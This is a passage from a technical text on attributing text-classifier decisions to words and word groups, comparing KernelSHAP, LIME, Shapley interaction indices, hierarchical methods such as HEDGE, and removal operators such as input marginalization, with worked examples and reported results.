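Local accuracy guarantees a correct prediction for the full text, but not for texts with only some of the words removed. KernelSHAP's explanation of the "never fails" game has a baseline of 1.0, a score of 1.0 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails". These correctly add up to 2.5 for the full text, and the two scores sum to 1.5, the effect of removing both words. But the explanation predicts log-odds of 2.0 when only "never" is present and 1.5 when only "fails" is present, while the actual values are −1.5 and −2.0. Both predictions have the wrong sign and are off by 3.5, half of the interaction of +7.0. For "Her acting fails to impress", the explanation predicts an 82% probability of being positive, while the classifier gives 12%.

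KernelSHAP had all four outputs, but an additive explanation has no separate score for the pair. It splits the interaction between the two words, giving them the same scores as two independent words worth 1.0 and 0.5.

Adding a third token makes the ambiguity worse. If the output is 6 when all three tokens are present and 0 otherwise, each token has a Shapley value of 2 and a Banzhaf value of 1.5. The values are the same if the output is 6 when at least one token is present and 0 otherwise. So a reader can't tell from either set of values whether the classifier needs all three tokens or any one of them.

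Removing groups of words reveals interactions between them only if the explanation can represent interactions. Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis includes a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME correctly gives high scores to all three words, but the scores don't show that when "food" is missing, the tree returns 1 only if "about" and "everything" are both present.

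A ranking of single words, without interaction scores, is still sometimes all a user needs to find a flaw in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one decision highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

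### Three ways to score pairs

Scores for pairs start from the two-word calculation of the previous section, repeated in different contexts. For tokens i and j and a set T of other tokens, the pair's interaction in the presence of T is

v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

When T is empty, this is the pair's Möbius term. When T contains other tokens, the result can differ, because the pair may interact strongly in a short fragment and weakly in a full sentence. An interaction index combines these values into one score. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, write that a sentiment classifier that works properly should show an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies.

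For single tokens, four conditions uniquely determine the Shapley value: linearity, symmetry, the dummy condition and efficiency. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two models to equal the sums of their scores. Symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable tokens, and the dummy condition requires a score of zero for a token that never affects the model's output. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the natural versions of these conditions for pairs do not determine a unique answer. Each index below keeps linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition, and adds or drops other conditions.

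**The pairwise Shapley interaction index** treats the pair as one fused token, adds all the tokens in a random order, and averages the pair's interaction given T, the set of tokens that came before it. Every size of T gets the same total weight. The index also equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always absent, which makes it easy to interpret. It doesn't satisfy efficiency, because the single-token scores are ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the total effect without the pair scores. In the "never fails" game, the single-token scores are 1.0 and 0.5 and the pair score is 7.0, so they add up to 8.5 instead of 1.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this can amplify interactions or give them what seems to be the wrong sign.

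**Shapley-Taylor** restores efficiency. The user chooses the largest combination to score, here a pair. Under the two-case formula in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), smaller combinations get exactly their Möbius terms, and the scores of the largest combinations also include all higher-order effects. For "never fails" the scores are −2.5, −3.0 and 7.0, which add up to 1.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that pair scores then mix real pair effects with effects of three or more tokens. Allowing larger combinations reduces the mixing but lengthens the explanation. In a pair's score, Shapley-Taylor also gives less weight to larger sets T, so the score depends most on heavily reduced texts.

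**Faith-Shap** extends KernelSHAP by fitting an equation with coefficients for both tokens and pairs. It uses the same kernel and still fits the empty and full texts exactly, so it keeps efficiency. The scores give the best predictions of the classifier's outputs that an equation of this form can make under that weighting. Higher-order effects are added to whichever scores reduce the prediction error most, which can include those of single tokens. With two words the fit is perfect, so the scores are again −2.5, −3.0 and 7.0.

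"Never" scores 1.0 under one index and −2.5 under the other two, for the same classifier and sentence, because the 1.0 includes half of the interaction and the −2.5 includes none of it. With three tokens, all three indices can disagree. The table uses the two games above, where the output is 6 when all three tokens are present in one game and when at least one is present in the other.

| Index | All three needed: each token | All three needed: each pair | Any one suffices: each token | Any one suffices: each pair |
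|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 5 | −3 |

All three indices distinguish the two games by the sign of the pair scores, which Shapley values alone couldn't do. But none of them can represent the rule exactly, because the explanation includes no groups larger than pairs and both games contain a three-way term of 6. Faith-Shap gives each token in the first game a score of −1, although no token there ever lowers the output. These negative scores correct for pair scores that are too large when only two tokens are present.

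Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor for assigning too much of the score to the largest combinations. Faith-Shap's scores predict the outputs better than Shapley-Taylor's in both games. In the first, where all three tokens are needed, Faith-Shap predicts −1 for a text with one of them and 1 for a text with two, where the true output is 0. Shapley-Taylor predicts 0 and 2, and its total squared error over the six partial texts is 12, compared with 6 for Faith-Shap. If a faithful explanation is one that predicts the classifier's outputs, Faith-Shap has the best claim to being faithful. Shapley-Taylor seems preferable for someone who wants to know what each word does in isolation, as long as nobody reads its pair scores as pure pair effects. Anyone who compares pair scores across papers needs to check both the index and the largest combination allowed. For example, allowing scores for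 triples reduces the first game's pair scores to zero under Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, but leaves them at 3 under the Shapley interaction index.

### The logit link

All of these methods can explain log-odds as easily as probabilities. The regression converts each recorded probability to log-odds before fitting, which statisticians call using a logit link. This conversion needs no further queries.

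KernelSHAP can predict a classifier's outputs more accurately when it is fitted to log-odds instead of probabilities. In the independent pair from the previous section, each cue adds 3 to the log-odds. KernelSHAP fitted to probabilities gives each cue 0.249, so it predicts 0.749 for a text with one cue, when the actual probability is 0.953. If it is fitted to log-odds, it gives each cue 3 and predicts every output exactly.

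Delaunay uses the name S1-SHAP for KernelSHAP with a logit link, applied to classifiers that return very confident probabilities. With three or more labels, he uses the log-odds of the predicted label against all the others combined, so each explanation requires fitting only one equation.

Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so Delaunay first limits every probability to the range from 0.0001 to 0.9999. Changing that limit tenfold in either direction barely affected his rankings and left the top five features the same. But the limit can bring back some of the distortion that the link is meant to remove, because it caps the log-odds at about 9.2. If two independent cues should each add 6 to the log-odds, the first raises them from 0 to 6 but the second appears to add only 3.2. Jev's rounding to two decimals is a more serious problem, because no transformation can recover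 the lost digits.

### Sampling error

Leave-one-out involves no random choices, so repeating the calculation on a deterministic classifier, one that always returns the same output for the same input, produces the same scores. Delaunay found that repeated requests to the classifiers he ran locally returned identical numbers, down to the last bit. For such classifiers, leave-one-out scores exactly measure the effect of removing each token, even when that effect does not reflect redundancy between tokens.

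LIME and KernelSHAP are exact in this sense only if they use every mask. Delaunay caps KernelSHAP at 512 masks, which is enough to cover every subset of a text with up to nine words. A 20-word text has more than a million subsets, so 512 masks cover only about 0.05%. Another random selection would produce somewhat different scores. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines which masks the computer draws, makes a run repeatable but doesn't make its scores more accurate.

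The "never fails" game shows that KernelSHAP's sampling error comes from interactions that its additive equation can't represent. Apart from the full and empty texts, which KernelSHAP always includes, there are only two masks, one that keeps "never" and one that keeps "fails". Suppose KernelSHAP draws ten masks at random. If each comes up five times, "never" scores 1.0 and "fails" scores 0.5. If the mask that keeps "never" comes up six times, the scores are 0.3 and 1.2, which reverses the ranking. If it comes up four times, they are 1.7 and −0.2, so "fails" changes sign. A five-five split happens only about a quarter of the time. If the words acted independently, every split containing both masks would give the correct scores, because the equation would fit all the outputs perfectly.

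*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) proposes paired sampling as a remedy. Whenever the method draws a mask, it also uses the complement, which keeps the tokens that the original mask removes. Each token is then present in exactly half of the sampled texts. In the two-word game, a single pair of masks gives 1.0 and 0.5. With longer texts, some error remains. Covert and Lee guarantee an improvement only for a modified version of KernelSHAP, and under a condition that some games may not meet. In their experiments, paired sampling reached the same accuracy with about nine times fewer samples on average, ranging from 2.5 times fewer on breast cancer data to almost 14 times fewer on credit data. All four datasets were tables, so the gain for text could be different.

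The variance of the scores is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many queries. Covert and Lee also show how to estimate this error while KernelSHAP runs. The method can calculate several independent sets of scores from smaller batches, measure how much they differ, and scale the result to the full sample. This gives a confidence interval for every score without extra queries. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

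Opinions on LIME's stability differ. Ribeiro and colleagues call it fairly robust to sampling noise because copies far from the original have little weight. Covert and Lee cite later work that found high variance when the number of samples is too small, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME's many variants, lists stability among the key gaps in research on the method. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores converge with enough copies, but the number their theorem requires is too large to help in choosing a sample size. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and, at the default bandwidth, includes a factor of e¹⁶⁰. In their tests, 5,000 copies were enough for LIME's scores to closely match the theoretical values over 100 runs on a review with 35 distinct words.

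Interaction scores are harder to estimate than single-token scores. Thies and colleagues analyse an estimator that reuses every sampled output for every score, and derive an upper limit on its variance. For a fixed number of queries, the limit grows with the logarithm of n for single tokens, in proportion to n for pairs, and in proportion to n² for triples. A pair score reported without an error estimate for a long text therefore deserves less trust than a single-word score from the same run.

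## Which words should be removed together?

A 20-word sentence contains more than a million groups of words, so a method that removes groups has to be selective. LIME and KernelSHAP pick groups at random, which works for scoring single words but almost never removes one particular phrase and nothing else. Allowing only groups of adjacent words cuts the number to 210, still far more than a reader could use. Other methods therefore choose groups deliberately. Some remove whole sentences or grammatical phrases, and others use the classifier's outputs to find words that jointly affect its decision.

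### Sentences and grammatical phrases

Sentences are the groups that take the fewest queries to test. Leave-one-out over a review with 30 sentences of any length needs 31 queries. But one sentence may contain evidence both for and against a class. If "superb" adds 3 to the log-odds and "tedious" subtracts 3, removing "The acting is superb but the plot is tedious" leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the sentence looks irrelevant.

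Phrases are less likely to mix evidence in this way. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) finds them with a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it modifies. The algorithm divides the resulting tree into phrases up to a maximum length and then merges some of the short ones. This takes no queries because the phrases depend only on the text. However, a classifier may not respond to grammatical units. English grammars usually treat "never" as modifying all of "fails to impress", so "never fails" isn't a complete phrase, even though these are the words that interact in the running example.

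### HEDGE: cutting where the interaction is weakest

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, use the classifier's outputs to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Their method, HEDGE, works down from the whole text to single words:

1. It starts with the whole text as one segment.
2. For every place where it could cut a segment in two, it measures the interaction between the left part and the right part.
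3. It makes the cut with the lowest interaction.
4. It scores the two new segments.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every segment is a single word, which takes n − 1 cuts.

Chen and colleagues measure interaction with the Shapley interaction index, using segments in place of tokens. Using all the other segments as context would take an exponential number of queries, so they use only two neighbouring segments, assuming that words interact mainly with their neighbours. Two neighbours can be present or absent in four combinations, and each combination needs four outputs, so testing one cut takes up to 16 queries.

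Suppose that the other four words in the "never fails" sentence have no effect. HEDGE works with probabilities, and at the start there are no neighbouring segments, so the interaction across a cut is

v(whole text) − v(left part) − v(right part) + v(∅).

A cut between "never" and "fails" gives 0.92 − 0.18 − 0.12 + 0.73 = 1.35. Any other cut leaves both words on the same side and gives 0.92 − 0.92 − 0.73 + 0.73 = 0. HEDGE therefore makes the other four cuts first and separates "never" from "fails" last, so the pair appears as a unit in the hierarchy.

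To score a segment, HEDGE replaces the rest of the text with padding. The score is the probability of the predicted label minus the highest probability of any other label. "Never fails" scores 0.85, "never" −0.64 and "fails" −0.76, so the words are negative separately and positive together. However, HEDGE doesn't subtract the score of an empty text. The classifier in this example predicts "positive" even for an empty text, so "to" scores 0.46 despite having no effect.

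Chen and colleagues found the same interaction in a real classifier. They used HEDGE to explain how two networks classified a positive film review containing "never fails". BERT, a language model from 2018, labelled the review correctly, and HEDGE showed the two words working together. HEDGE showed no such interaction for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order, which labelled the review negative.

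HEDGE splits the text where the interaction is lowest, which may be below zero. Redundant words have a negative interaction, so HEDGE tends to separate them early. It gives both "superb" and "brilliant" high scores because it tests each segment on its own, whereas leave-one-out gives both words zero. But the hierarchy doesn't show that either word would have been enough.

#### Do the groups help?

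Chen and colleagues compared HEDGE with seven other methods by deleting the 20% of words that each method scored highest and measuring the average fall in the predicted label's probability. For BERT, the fall on the short film reviews in SST was 0.479 with HEDGE and 0.464 with leave-one-out. On the longer reviews in IMDB, it was 0.411 with HEDGE and 0.335 with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out could do better than HEDGE when fewer words were deleted.

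These results provide little evidence about the groups, because the test used only the scores of single words at the bottom of the hierarchy. Those scores would have been the same if HEDGE had split the text in any other order. HEDGE's advantage over leave-one-out comes from scoring each word on its own instead of removing it from the full text.

In another test, Chen and colleagues examined the groups themselves by scattering the words of each review's most important segment at random through the rest of the text. This lowered BERT's probability for the predicted label by 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB, compared with 0.020 and 0.050 for the LSTM. Words that depend on each other should lose some of their effect when scattered, but scattering also disrupts the grammar. The test compared these segments only with those from one other method, so it isn't clear how much scattering random segments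 of the same length would have lowered the probability.

Brom's experiment with planted words provides more recent evidence in HEDGE's favour, because HEDGE detected redundant words almost as well as the Shapley interaction index did.

### Building groups from single words

The opposite approach starts with single words and merges them. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) introduced an early version, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*. ACD scores phrases by contextual decomposition, which leaves every word in place and divides the values in each layer of the network into a part due to the phrase alone and a part that involves other words. The phrase's share of the final output is its score. Starting from single words, ACD selects the highest-scoring groups and tries extending them by one adjacent word at a time. Since it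 needs the network's internal values, it can't explain a commercial service that returns only probabilities.

Chen and colleagues tried a bottom-up version of HEDGE, which merges segments instead of cutting the text, and found that it performed worse. They attribute this to the large number of segments at the start, when estimates of interaction are least accurate. Early mistakes then affect every later merger. In "a waste of good performance", the bottom-up version joined "waste" and "good" only in the last step, while the top-down version kept "waste of good" together as a phrase.

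#### Words that are far apart

HEDGE and ACD can group only adjacent words. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that this restriction makes explanations less faithful, because BERT and similar models relate all the words in a text to each other at once. In one of their examples, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the decision depends on "available" in one sentence and "has a" in the other. A method limited to adjacent words can't show this connection until it has merged almost everything in between.

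The paper's method, HE, can merge any two groups of words. At each step, it merges the two that most affect each other's scores. Under leave-one-out scoring, "fails" scores 4.0 with "never" present and −3.0 without it, a change of 7.0. The score of "never" also changes by 7.0, from 4.5 to −2.5, when "fails" is removed. The total for the pair is 14.0, so HE would merge these two words first.

HE ignores the sign of the changes, so it also merges redundant pairs, which HEDGE tends to separate. But it can miss redundancy among three words. If "superb", "brilliant" and "masterly" are each enough for a positive label, removing any two still leaves the third, so no pair appears to interact and HE has no basis for merging any of them.

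Ju and colleagues tested HE with BERT on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. They deleted the top 10% or 20% of words or replaced them with padding. On average, the predicted label's probability fell by 62.8 points with HE, 56.2 with LIME, 54.7 with HEDGE and 52.5 with leave-one-out.

They also tested versions of HE that differed only in how they chose which groups to merge. A version that could merge only adjacent groups did better than methods without groups, and the unrestricted version did better still on both tasks. Merging groups at random helped slightly on film reviews and not at all on sentence pairs. So the improvement doesn't come simply from having more groups to choose from, and restricting mergers to adjacent groups does seem to worsen results.

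Removing the restriction also requires more computation, since HE needs about n² scores for a text of n words, or 10,000 for 100 words. *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a faster method called Poincaré Explanation. It maps the classifier's internal representation of each word into hyperbolic space, which suits tree structures. One map reflects the labels and another reflects the grammar of the sentence. The method then decides which words to join using distances in this space and the effects of removals.

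PE built its hierarchies about six times as fast as a version of HE based on LIME. On film reviews, deleting PE's top 20% of words lowered the probability by 0.235 more than deleting the top 20% from the leave-one-out version of HE. On Yelp reviews, the difference was 0.067.

However, PE handles redundancy poorly. The paper presents its measure of a word's contribution as an estimate of the Shapley value, but the formula is v(N) − v(N without i), which is leave-one-out. Its justification is that the full text already captures what a word contributes in smaller contexts. A redundant pair is a counterexample, because both words have leave-one-out scores of zero but nonzero Shapley values.

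All these comparisons used BERT or older networks, and the size of the gains could be quite different for current models.

### What a phrase does in general

"Fails" has a leave-one-out score of +4.0 in the running example, although most reviewers use it as a negative word. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduces sampling and occlusion (SOC), which measures a phrase's effect across many contexts. SOC replaces a fixed number of words around the phrase with alternatives sampled from a language model. It runs the classifier on the new text, then masks the phrase and runs the classifier again. The phrase's score is the average difference between the two outputs over many samples. SOC leaves words further away unchanged, so replacing more of the surrounding words makes the score less specific to the original text.

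Suppose SOC samples replacements for "never" to measure the effect of "fails". In one sample out of ten, the language model generates "never" again, and "fails" adds 4.0 to the log-odds. In the other nine, it generates words such as "often", and "fails" subtracts 3.0. The average effect is 0.1 × 4.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = −2.3.

Both scores are correct. The +4.0 measures how much the decision on this review depends on "fails", while the −2.3 measures how the classifier responds to "fails" in similar sentences. Someone disputing a decision about a particular text needs the first kind of score. The second is more useful for checking what the classifier has learned about a word, but it could mislead a reader who took it to explain this decision.

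Jin and colleagues vary the context for another reason. They want to measure what two phrases gain by being combined, so they compare the effect of the whole with the effects of its parts. Removing "never fails" lowers the log-odds by 1.5. Subtracting the two words' leave-one-out scores from this gives 1.5 − 4.5 − 4.0 = −7.0, which has the wrong sign because each of those scores already includes the interaction between the words. Scoring each word only in contexts without the other gives 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.0 = +7.0, the correct Möbius term. They show that contextual decomposition has a similar problem, because the contribution it assigns to a phrase still depends on the surrounding words.

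SOC needs two queries per sample, so scoring one phrase with 20 samples takes 40 queries, while removing the phrase from the original text takes one. The score also depends on which contexts are likely under the language model. Jin and colleagues trained theirs on the classifier's training data, and a model trained on other texts could produce different scores.

### Refining only the important sentences

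Even leave-one-out needs many queries for long documents. A document with 40 sentences of 20 words needs 801 queries to score every word. Coarse-to-fine attribution scores whole sentences first, then scores words only in the most important ones. With leave-one-out and three selected sentences, this takes 41 queries for the sentences and 60 for the words, or 101 in total.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built a system of this kind, called MExGen, for models that write summaries or answer questions. When it refines a sentence, it leaves the others whole, so the final explanation can contain scores for both sentences and words. They tried three ways of calculating the scores. One was leave-one-out. Another, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by removing each unit only together with nearby units. The third, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time and uses a number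 of queries proportional to the number of units.

C-LIME, L-SHAP and leave-one-out all divided the text in the same way, so differences between them show the benefit of removing several units together. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20% of the tokens in order of importance and measured how quickly the output changed. Leave-one-out scored between 13.2 and 59.9 across five combinations of model and dataset, and C-LIME beat it in all five, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. L-SHAP beat it in four and tied in the fifth. The gains are consistent but mostly small. In a survey, 88 machine learning practitioners showed no significant preference between explanations that scored only sentences and those that also scored smaller units.

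*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) applies Shapley values first to passages, then to sentences in the passages that score above a threshold, and finally to words. Ordinary sampling of Shapley values took 12 to 20 hours to explain one answer based on ten documents. This method took about an hour, partly because it also used a faster way of generating answers to the altered inputs.

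#### How redundant sentences can disappear

Coarse-to-fine attribution works only if the first level identifies the right sentences. Suppose a review has three sentences, and the classifier's log-odds are 0 without any of them:

| Sentence | Effect on the log-odds | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The acting is superb." | +3 if A, B or both are present | 0 | 1.5 |
| B: "The script is brilliant." | shared with A | 0 | 1.5 |
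| C: "I saw it on a Tuesday." | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out ranks C first, so a method that refines only the top sentence will examine the words in "I saw it on a Tuesday" and never test "superb" or "brilliant". Shapley values at the first level avoid this mistake because A and B both score well above C. L-SHAP avoids it only if A and B are close enough for it to remove them together, and in a long review they may not be.

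Even if the method selects sentence A and divides it into words, removing "superb" has no effect while B stays whole, because B is enough for the positive label. The method has to be able to remove words from both sentences at the same time. A simple precaution is to remove all the low-scoring sentences together before ruling them out. In this example, one extra query would show the log-odds falling from 3.2 to 0.2.

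*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses MExGen with L-SHAP to explain how three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions about short passages. It divides only the top-ranked sentence into words, which is probably adequate for questions whose answers are in one sentence but would be riskier for a review that expresses the same opinion several times.

### Searching for the most influential set

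Another option is to decide how many tokens to remove and search for the set whose removal has the greatest effect. In the three-sentence review, the best pair of sentences to remove is A and B, which can be found by searching every pair even though neither sentence matters when removed alone. Trying every set is impractical for longer texts, because there are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose 12 tokens from 120.

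Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, introduced parallel local search for this purpose. It begins with ten random sets of tokens of the required size. In each set, it repeatedly swaps a selected token for an unselected one, runs the classifier and keeps the change only if the result improves. If it has already tried a set, it continues swapping until it reaches a new one. A budget of 1,000 queries gives each search 100 attempts.

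They ran separate searches for comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted label's probability when the selected tokens are removed, and sufficiency, the fall when only those tokens remain. A lower sufficiency score is better. They tested both searches on six datasets, training ten BERT classifiers on each, and compared the results with LIME and with a random search that keeps the best of 1,000 random sets.

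The table gives the comprehensiveness results in percentage points, averaged over sets containing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. The datasets are ordered by text length, shortest first.

| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (shortest reviews only) | 52.4 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| SNLI | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
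| MultiRC | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |

The largest gains were on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, where parallel local search beat LIME by 20.8 points and random search by 17.0. On the short SST-2 reviews, Hase and colleagues could test every possible set, and both searches came within 0.2 points of the best result. Random search was also surprisingly good at finding sufficient sets, beating LIME in nine of ten comparisons across the other five datasets and two ways of training the classifiers.

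Parallel local search has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises the same quantity that the test measures. LIME fits one equation to the classifier's outputs and uses the resulting scores for sets of every size. The results therefore show that the highest-scoring words often aren't the most influential set, but LIME's individual scores could still be accurate. The 20.8-point gain comes from classifiers with ordinary training. For classifiers that had also trained on masked text, the gain on BoolQ was about 11.5 points, and LIME did slightly better than parallel local search on MultiRC.

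The results also depend on the number of queries allowed. In the main test, parallel local search had 1,000 queries for each of the four set sizes, while a single LIME ranking could be used for all four. When Hase and colleagues divided 1,000 queries among the four sizes, LIME had better comprehensiveness scores on the three datasets with the longest texts. On FEVER, LIME scored 33.9 and parallel local search scored 25.8.

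The words in a set found this way don't necessarily interact. If two words have an effect only together, removing either one eliminates that effect, so removing the other as well doesn't increase comprehensiveness. The search also doesn't show what each word contributes to the set.

De Cao and colleagues raised a more basic objection, using the example of a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "more 8s", so a search for a small sufficient set may return just one digit, although the model counted them all. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault is in the goal given to the search. If an explanation should identify every token the model used, researchers need to define "used" precisely and search for that instead. This is a fair defence of searching, but a set chosen for sufficiency can still leave out most of the evidence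 behind a decision.

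## What should stand in place of the removed text?

Every score so far depends on what the classifier receives in place of the removed words. The running example deletes them, but a method could also replace them with a blank symbol or another word, and each choice might give a different output. The removal operator is how a method deletes or replaces the words. The table shows four operators, with ○ for a zero vector and ▢ for a special symbol.

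| Removal operator | "Never" removed | "Never fails" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Her acting fails to impress | Her acting to impress |
| Zero vector | Her acting ○ fails to impress | Her acting ○ ○ to impress |
| Mask, padding or unknown-word symbol | Her acting ▢ fails to impress | Her acting ▢ ▢ to impress |
| Words from a language model | Her acting often fails to impress | Her acting always manages to impress |

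Deletion works on any classifier, but it shortens the text and moves the later words forward. The zero-vector operator keeps the removed token's position and sets its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the network, to zero. This requires access to the network's internals. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) points out that zeroing the embedding is equivalent to inserting a mask symbol whose embedding is zero.

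The special symbols normally serve other purposes. Padding fills the unused space after short texts, the unknown-word symbol replaces words outside the vocabulary, and the mask symbol marks the words that models like BERT learn to predict in their initial training. Papers don't always distinguish these replacements clearly. For example, "zero erasure" can mean using a zero vector or the padding symbol, which is token number zero in BERT's vocabulary.

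Filling the gap with a language model produces the most natural text, but the classifier also uses the inserted words as evidence. For example, "always manages" is about as positive as the phrase it replaces.

### Lost evidence or strange text?

Deleting "fails" from "Her acting fails to impress" leaves "Her acting to impress", which is probably unlike the film reviews a classifier was trained on. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. A classifier's output on them is unreliable, so a change in output may reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the loss of evidence.

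In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) replace the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with padding. The predicted label's probability drops from 0.979 to 0.890, a fall of 1.75 in log-odds, although the comma hardly affects the sentiment. They argue that networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, which inflates the scores of unimportant tokens. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls systematic distortions of this kind "missingness bias".

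When removing words makes a text unreadable, the effect can look like an interaction between those words. Suppose two words carry no evidence, and the text stays readable if either is removed but not if both are. If the unreadable version lowers the log-odds by 1.0, both words have leave-one-out scores of zero, while removing them together has an effect of 1.0. Their pair term is −1.0, the same as for two redundant pieces of evidence, so this pair could be wrongly reported as a finding about how the classifier uses evidence.

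### Averaging over plausible words

One response is to make the altered texts more natural. Hase and colleagues favour this partly because an explanation's meaning should match how readers interpret it, and few readers would expect a word's score to include the effect of broken text on the classifier.

Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalization, which replaces a token with many plausible words and averages the results:

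average(i) = Σ p(w | rest of the text) × p(label | text with w in place of token i), summed over candidate words w

score(i) = log-odds of p(label | full text) − log-odds of average(i)

To get the first probability, they put a mask symbol at position i and have BERT predict the missing word. For the second, they run the classifier with each candidate in that position. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so they skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

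In the running example, suppose BERT gives "never" a 10% chance and divides the rest among words such as "often", which leave the classifier's probability at 0.12. The average probability is 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.20, or −1.4 in log-odds. "Never" therefore scores 2.5 − (−1.4) = 3.9, compared with 4.5 under deletion.

The formula extends to groups of words. To replace "never fails", BERT fills one gap and then uses that choice to fill the other, so that the two words fit together. But with ten candidates for each gap, the number of queries grows tenfold with each added word, from 100 for a two-word phrase to 1,000 for a three-word phrase.

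#### The evidence for it

Kim and colleagues claimed that input marginalization identifies important tokens more accurately than erasure. To test this, they replaced the tokens each method scored highest with words sampled from BERT, until 20% of the text had changed. They plotted the classifier's probability as the tokens were replaced and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller when the probability falls faster. Across 700 sentences from film reviews, the area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for erasure with the unknown-word symbol and 0.528 for erasure with padding.

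They also compared the scores with human sentiment labels for individual words. Words labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding. This is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness, because a classifier may respond to words that people consider neutral.

### The reply in "Double Trouble"

*Double Trouble* repeats the comparison and adds leave-one-out by plain deletion, a baseline that Kim and colleagues left out. It also runs the area test in two ways, by deleting words and by replacing them with BERT's top suggestion. Lower numbers are better.

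| Dataset | Operator in the test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Replacement by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | Replacement by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method ranks first when the test handles removed text the same way the method does. The original test of input marginalization used BERT to replace words, as the method does, so its result doesn't show that the method is better.

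The paper uses six metrics in all, on three datasets. The other four are two tests that retrain the classifier, agreement with words that people highlighted, and a check on whether the scores change when the classifier's last layer is random. Input marginalization has no advantage on any of these four. In one retraining test, removing the top 10% of words cut the accuracy of new classifiers from 92.6% to 74.6% when leave-one-out chose the words, and to 76.2% when input marginalization did. A larger fall is better, and this was the only statistically significant difference in six retraining comparisons. The two methods therefore look about equally good in the retraining tests, which the paper ran only on film reviews.

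One explanation is that deleting a single word does little damage. It lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset with about 299 tokens per example. Replacing the word with BERT's suggestions lowered accuracy by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points. But accuracy is a coarse measure of damage. The comma in "clearly, great fun" got an inflated score even though the label didn't change, so deletion may distort the scores even when accuracy falls only slightly.

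#### Why predictable words get almost no credit

The more serious objection concerns the formula itself. Let q be the language model's probability for the original word. A share q of the average then comes from the unchanged text, where the output can't fall. Measured in probability, the score is

(1 − q) × (output on the full text − average output with the other candidates).

As q approaches 1, the score approaches zero, no matter how much the classifier relies on the word. The next table shows the log-odds score of "never" for the same classifier with three language models.

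| Language model's probability for "never" | Average output | Score of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.1 |

"Fails" would probably do badly too, because "never fails to" is a set phrase and a good language model would often predict the missing verb.

In *Double Trouble*, BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on sentence pairs and 65% on reading comprehension. When it guessed correctly, its average probability for the word was between 0.81 and 0.86. The paper concludes that such a word can score at most about 0.19. That limit applies to probabilities, but input marginalization uses log-odds, so scores can be much larger when the classifier is very confident. For example, if the classifier's probability is 0.9999 for the full text and close to 0 with every other candidate, a word to which BERT gives a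 probability of 0.81 still scores about 7.8.

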